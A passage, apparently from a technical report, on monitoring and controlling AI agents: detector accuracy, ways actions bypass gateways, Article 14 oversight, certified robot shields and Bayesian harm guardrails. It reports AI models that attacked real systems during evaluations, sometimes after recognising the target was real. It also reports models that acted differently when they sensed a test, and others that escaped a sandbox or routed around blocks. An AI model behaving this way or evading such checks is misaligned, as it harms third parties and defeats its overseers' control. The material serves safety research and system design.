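| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 30% | 45% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13% | 40% | 43% |

For these models, Gurram could judge the answers only with a simple text-matching rule, which agreed with human annotators no better than chance, so even a good monitor could look random. The evidence from GPT-4o-mini is stronger because Gurram also checked its tool calls and answers against the correct tool results. Of the 186 tasks that the monitor stopped, the model had answered 100 wrongly in a separate run without the monitor, fewer than the roughly 130 that random stopping would have caught. Under the text-matching rule, the monitor had seemed to help, with wrong answers falling from 56% to 33% of tasks, compared with 37% for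 random stopping. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the tools were simulated, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

The monitor also missed errors that produce no error message. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one correct argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as a different city or another patient's number. The rule for tool errors stopped 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the replacement. Looking up the wrong patient is a high-stakes error, but the call still runs normally. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments with the user's request, which would target such errors directly.

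A monitor based on activations can fail the same comparison. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied agents in a text-based household game with added loopholes, such as an action that selects an easier grader. They measured activations associated with reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. Flagging the 20% of steps that this signal ranked riskiest caught 19.7% of the steps followed by a bad action, no more than random flagging would catch. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation raised the share caught to 30.6%.

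Monitoring the activations alone caught 67.9% of the much rarer steps that were followed by an explicit use of a loophole, while monitoring the combined signals caught 60.3%. The value of a signal therefore depends on which errors the developer wants to catch. The activations may indicate a tendency to cheat, but the agent can act on it only where the game has a loophole. The model with the strongest reward-hacking activations was not the one that used the loopholes most.

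### Actions that never reach the check

The detection rate d in the decision rule assumes that every action passes through the check. Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and determined which ones a control can check from each position. A gateway for web-based tools, with no other restrictions, reliably checks only one of the 15. The agent can start a program that opens its own network connection, bypassing the gateway. The harness's permission system checks five paths. It can check the command that starts a background program, but not what that program does later.

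A control in the operating system's kernel, the part that handles access to files and the network, could check 13 of the 15 paths. But it receives much less information about each action. It can detect that a process opened a certain file, but not which tool call caused this or what the user had asked for, so it has little basis for estimating the stakes.

The researchers tested these positions with a fixed set of 15 actions and separately recorded what happened in the kernel. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including direct network connections, file writes and access to stored passwords, took effect unchecked. A kernel control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it did not monitor the operations they used. No language model took part in these tests, so they show which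 routes are unchecked but not how often agents use them.

In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose that 20 of the 100 high-stakes actions bypass the gateway. The expected high-stakes loss is 280 euros, the same as when the classifier misses 20. Improving the classifier would not help, because it never receives these actions. The developer has to close the path, for example by blocking all network connections outside the gateway, or add a control elsewhere.

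An agent may try another way to complete a task when a control blocks its first attempt. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that carried out transactions for customers. The controls stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, fewer than one task in twenty ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues note that this result comes from a single study and needs replication. Developers can measure the effect in their own systems by counting tasks that end safely and correctly instead of blocked actions.

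### Human approval and Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk is a legal category that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so the article does not cover every agent. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

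It also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the example, only one action in a thousand is wrong. A reviewer who handles 100 requests a day sees a wrong one about every ten days and may start approving requests without reading them. If this reduces the detection rate from 90% to 50%, the expected high-stakes loss rises from 100 to 500 euros. Asking for approval of all 10,000 actions would make this worse and, at half a minute each, would take 83 hours. A developer can measure the detection rate by occasionally adding test requests that contain a known error.

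For certain systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The decision rule can also be used to judge when a second reviewer is worth the cost. If the first reviewer misses 10% of errors and the second detects 90% of those, a second check of an action that would cause 10,000 euros of harm if wrong saves 90 cents on average, slightly less than the 1 euro it costs. The second check is worthwhile when the harm exceeds about 11,100 euros, if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same errors.

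## Whether the guarantees carry over to open-ended systems

None of the monitors for AI agents has a proof like the one for the cart on its track. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on safety methods for language-model agents and found no system that formally guarantees that a whole task ends safely. The guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. To judge whether this could change, we can list what the control proofs require and check whether a general-purpose agent can meet those requirements.

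### What the proofs need

| Requirement | Cart on its track | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| A measured state that captures what matters | Position and velocity | Partly met: the agent reads only a part of what it can affect |
| A function that scores danger or progress | Control cost, distance to the limits | An estimate by a language model or a person |
| A bound on what one action can change | Follows from the equations of motion | Only where permissions set one |
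| Errors that do not depend on whether anyone checks | Met: the network is a fixed function of the state | Doubtful: the input may reveal a test |

When an agent deletes a file, its input text can be the same whether or not another server holds a backup, so a proof about that text cannot show whether the deletion is safe or harmful.

A control engineer can calculate the danger from a formula, but for an agent, someone first has to turn a requirement such as "do not share confidential data" into a condition that software can check. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 25 to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the intended meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation may be valid without showing that the agent meets the original requirement.

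The Lipschitz constant limits how far one wrong action can move the cart. A command line has no similar limit, and one extra character can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a folder. But the developer can impose limits. If the agent's account can pay out at most 50 euros a day, a wrong payment cannot cost more than that, whatever led the agent to make it.

The cart's network computes the same action in a given state whether or not anyone is checking, so its test results also hold in use. A language model is a fixed function too, but its input often contains hints that it is in a test. The test and the real task are then different states, and a low error rate in one does not guarantee a low error rate in the other.

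### Certifying only the module that acts

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* meets these requirements for a robot by leaving the large model out of the proof. In its design, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) condenses camera images and instructions into 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A much smaller network, with two layers of 32 neurons, takes the context and a few safety readings, such as distances from a laser scanner, and outputs the robot's action.

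The safety rules refer only to these readings. In the indoor task, for example, the robot must not drive forward when the scanner measures less than 20 centimetres straight ahead. The verifier looks for regions in which the small network obeys the rules for every possible context, whatever the foundation model has misread or made up. This would hold even if the foundation model behaved differently in tests, because the proof's only assumption about the model is that its output stays between −1 and 1. The indoor robot also moves forward by at most 6.3 centimetres per step, which limits the effect of any one action.

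Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action, as in the 2024 method on which FEARL builds. The researchers tested four versions in simulation:

| Task | Certified volume | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (flat arena) | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
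| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

In three of the four versions, the shield lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. The fourth was built on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. In that version, the shield prevented about 3 violations per 100 runs but also reduced the number of successes by about 12. The researchers note that a replacement action is safe but not necessarily good for the task. For instance, the robot may keep proposing the same blocked move until its 500 steps run out.

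A variant of the indoor policy also ran, without retraining, on a real wheeled robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot never collided. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to 5 out of 18. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five collisions occurring in the unshielded runs, so it probably helped. But 18 runs are too few to show how safe the shielded robot is. A robot that collides in 15% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

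When the tracking system once reported a wrong position, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because its safety readings come only from the laser scanner. If a beam returns no valid reading, however, the software sets its distance to the maximum of 3 metres, so an obstacle that the laser fails to register, such as a glass door, counts as free space.

### Certified volume and time spent in certified states

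Three bounds connect the certified volume with the robot's behaviour. Let u be the uncertified share of the input space. Let K be the highest density with which the policy visits any part of that space, where K = 1 means that it visits all parts equally often. The verifier works by sampling, so a share ρ of the certified region may be wrongly certified. The researchers aimed for at most 0.5%, with 99.99% confidence. Then:

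- The state is in the uncertified region, where the shield is on, for at most K·u of the steps.
- The shielded policy breaks a rule in at most K·ρ·(1 − u) of the steps, with K measured for the shielded policy.
- The shield lowers the expected return by at most T·K·u·R, where T is the number of steps in a run and R is the highest return that a run can earn.

For the indoor task with the custom model, u is 21.1%. With K = 1, the shield would be on for at most 21.1% of the steps and the robot would break a rule in at most 0.4% of them. But K = 1 requires the policy to visit all inputs equally often, which no real policy does. If this one used only half the range of each of its 23 inputs, K would be at least 2²³, or about 8 million, and both limits would far exceed 100%. The third bound is uninformative even with K = 1, because over 500 steps it allows a loss 105 times the highest possible return.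 The bounds explain why a larger certified region helps, but they are too loose to predict how these robots behave.

The share of the input space that is uncertified can differ widely from the share of time the shield is active. For the physical robot, 22.9% of the input space was uncertified, but the shield was active in only 7.8% of steps. In simulation, the SmolVLA version had a larger certified volume than the other indoor version, yet the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often.

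Certified volume also includes states in which the rules forbid nothing. In the outdoor task, the ten rules apply only within 2 metres of an edge and only for certain headings, and these states make up a quarter of the input space. The other three quarters may account for 75 of the 82.7 percentage points. If so, the remaining 7.7 points cover only 31% of the part where the rules apply. The same calculation gives 98% for the Playground. A designer who wants to know how well a network handles dangerous states therefore needs the certified share of those states alone.

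The rules can also have gaps. Near an edge, the outdoor robot must not drive forward if its heading is within 45 degrees of directly toward the edge. At 50 degrees, driving forward still brings it closer with every step, but no rule forbids it. The shielded runs in simulation recorded no violations, but the verifier checks only the rules it receives, so it cannot detect a missing one.

The researchers name a broader limit: the rules can refer only to what simple safety sensors measure. A rule against putting a glass down near the edge of a table requires recognizing the glass, which the uncertified foundation model does. Many rules for an office agent have the same problem, since no sensor measures whether an email contains a trade secret. A spending limit is easier because software can read the amount of a payment. The robots also choose from only three or four actions, so a tiny network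 can make the final choice. For an agent that writes its own commands, a small certified module could at most accept or reject what the large model proposes.

### Bounding the probability of harm when the true model is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a guarantee that does not depend on a known model of the world. They start from a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm in the present context. Bayes' rule assigns each theory a probability of being true, which rises as the theory predicts new data better than its rivals.

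Averaging the harm estimates is risky, because the correct theory may be in a worried minority. The proposed guardrail instead goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps those whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. Suppose α is 0.012:

| Theory | Probability of being true | Running total | Estimated harm |
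|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 99% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 100% | 90% |

Theory D's probability is below the required 1.2%, so the guardrail drops it. The highest risk estimate among the other three theories is 20%, whereas the average over all four is 3.1%. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 5%, averaging would permit the action, but the cautious rule would block it.

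The guarantee holds if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true theory, so it never underestimates the harm in any context. If the four theories started out equally likely and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0125, as it is here. The data do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes.

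This proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. A longer list makes that more plausible but also makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail would keep nearly every theory until the data almost ruled it out. The proof also assumes that someone has defined harm, that the theories' probabilities can be calculated exactly, and that the true theory's harm estimate is correct.

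Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with 1,024 possible reward rules. In each of up to 25 rounds, the agent picks one of ten actions and receives a reward, and it dies if the reward is above a threshold. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging. A 95% guarantee would require a very cautious α, below 0.00005.

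The researchers list limiting this caution as an open problem, along with calculating the probabilities fast enough and correcting for errors in a learned harm estimator. An agent might learn to find actions whose harm the estimator underestimates. They do address one form of tampering, in which an agent alters the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, so with a small enough α the guardrail is likely to keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

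Two years later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described how to train a network that estimates such probabilities. Training rewards the network for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. They proved that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of accuracy before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share.

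Neither number can be calculated directly. The researchers argue that both are small because a serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. This argument is less convincing if a single false belief, for example that the environment is a simulation, makes every step look harmless at once. The argument also excludes honest mistakes and misuse. Red-teamers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of accuracy, but failing to find any would not prove it.

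The work has not yet produced a proven guardrail for agents. The 2026 paper gives only a list of requirements for preparing the training data, which is an essential step. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a way to monitor and block other AI systems, but notes that the safety argument does not cover larger agents built on it. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal, and its immediate goal, according to The Logic, is a tool that attaches to existing models.

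### Harm from steps that each look acceptable

The risk of a whole task can be high even when the risk of each action is limited. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. To keep the total risk below 10%, the risk of each action would have to stay below about 0.4%. In the game, the agent often died when the guardrail permitted a 10% risk per action, even when the guardrail used the true theory.

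The 2026 paper therefore sets one threshold for a single answer and another for everything the system does. Both are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the probability is 1% if the system does nothing, and each answer may raise the log-odds by 0.1. One answer then raises the probability to 1.1%. If the effects add up, 25 answers raise it to 11%. With a total threshold of 0.5, the system could give five such answers, or fifty that each raise the log-odds by 0.01, and either would raise the probability to about 1.6%.

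The budget works only if the increases add up in this way, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designer to prove that they do. They may not when steps do harm only in combination, as when the agent moves an internal file and later creates a public link. The guardrail therefore needs a record of earlier steps.

Control engineers avoid this problem because the state includes the accumulated effect. If the robot by the wall may cover at most half of the remaining distance in each step, it never reaches the wall. The same rule works for an agent when software can count the harm. If the agent has a budget of 1,000 euros and each payment may use at most 10% of what is left, at least 348 euros remain after ten payments. RATION's limits on tool calls also count what has accumulated, although they only hold the agent temporarily and then loosen. None of these budgets covers harm that nobody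 counts, such as damage to a customer's trust.

Designers must also decide what the agent should do when its budget runs out. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares giving an answer with withholding it, and treats withholding as the cautious choice. This may be wrong for an agent, since stopping halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy for such cases. In the Simplex architecture, the trusted controller fills this role, and it has to take over while recovery is still possible.

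### When the system misjudges its situation

Checks graded by stakes fail if the estimate of the stakes is wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an example. Claude models were tested on breaking into fictional computer systems to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organizations.

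In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

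The commands were attacks on real companies, though they would have been harmless in a simulation. A monitor that judged the stakes from the prompt would have rated them as low. Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring and filters used in its released products, and says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

One reply is that the estimate of the stakes should include the chance of being wrong. About one run in 23,500 ended in a breach. If a breach costs a million euros on average, the expected loss is about 43 euros per run. A check that prevents 90% of breaches is then worth up to 38 euros per run, even though nearly every run is harmless. A developer who set the stakes to zero because "this is only a simulation" would not have paid for any check.

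Where possible, it is better to measure the situation than to assume it. An engineer can estimate the grip of the road from gentle braking. Similarly, a program can try to reach an outside address before the test begins, and stop the test if the connection succeeds. Anthropic says that validating all internet access paths in advance and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to surface the problem sooner.

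Knowing the true situation is not enough, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing its target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there. In July, Anthropic had considered its own three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes a later statement in which the company also blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. Anthropic has since said that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe. It has added a test with a misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

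### When behaviour depends on expected checks

An audit can also miss a problem because the system behaves differently where it expects less checking. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that found that models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. A model can do this without intending to deceive. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the research model attacked while it believed its targets were simulated and stopped once it concluded that they were real.

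With graded monitoring, the error rate p in the decision rule may therefore depend on the monitoring itself. In the earlier example, the developer checks only the 100 high-stakes actions out of 10,000. Errors in the other 9,900 cost about 50 euros at an error rate of 0.1%. If that rate rises to 5% because these actions go unchecked, the loss rises to 2,475 euros. The checked actions would still have an error rate of 0.1%, so the developer would not notice the increase.

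The developer can detect the difference by also checking a random 2% of the ordinary actions. These 198 extra checks cost 198 euros, which is more than the ordinary errors would cost at the expected rate, but they provide evidence about whether that rate is right. If the error rate were 5%, checks that detect 90% of errors would find about nine, making the change obvious. A rise to 0.5% would be harder to detect, and the checks would find no errors in about four out of ten cases.

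The sample is representative only if the system cannot predict which actions the developer will check. The developer can ensure this by drawing the sample from the logs afterwards. But this check comes too late to stop an action, and it finds only errors that the reviewer can recognize.

Random checks are also too sparse for rare but serious errors. The developer therefore needs minimum protections for every action, however low its estimated stakes. These could be complete logs, a lightweight monitor, and fixed limits on network access and irreversible deletions. Fixed limits are especially useful because they don't depend on an estimate of the stakes or on how the system behaves when it predicts that it won't be checked.

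OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, and has since expanded it. The incident that led to Anthropic's review began outside both kinds of work. According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now requires its strictest security safeguards for all cyber-related work, regardless of the model.
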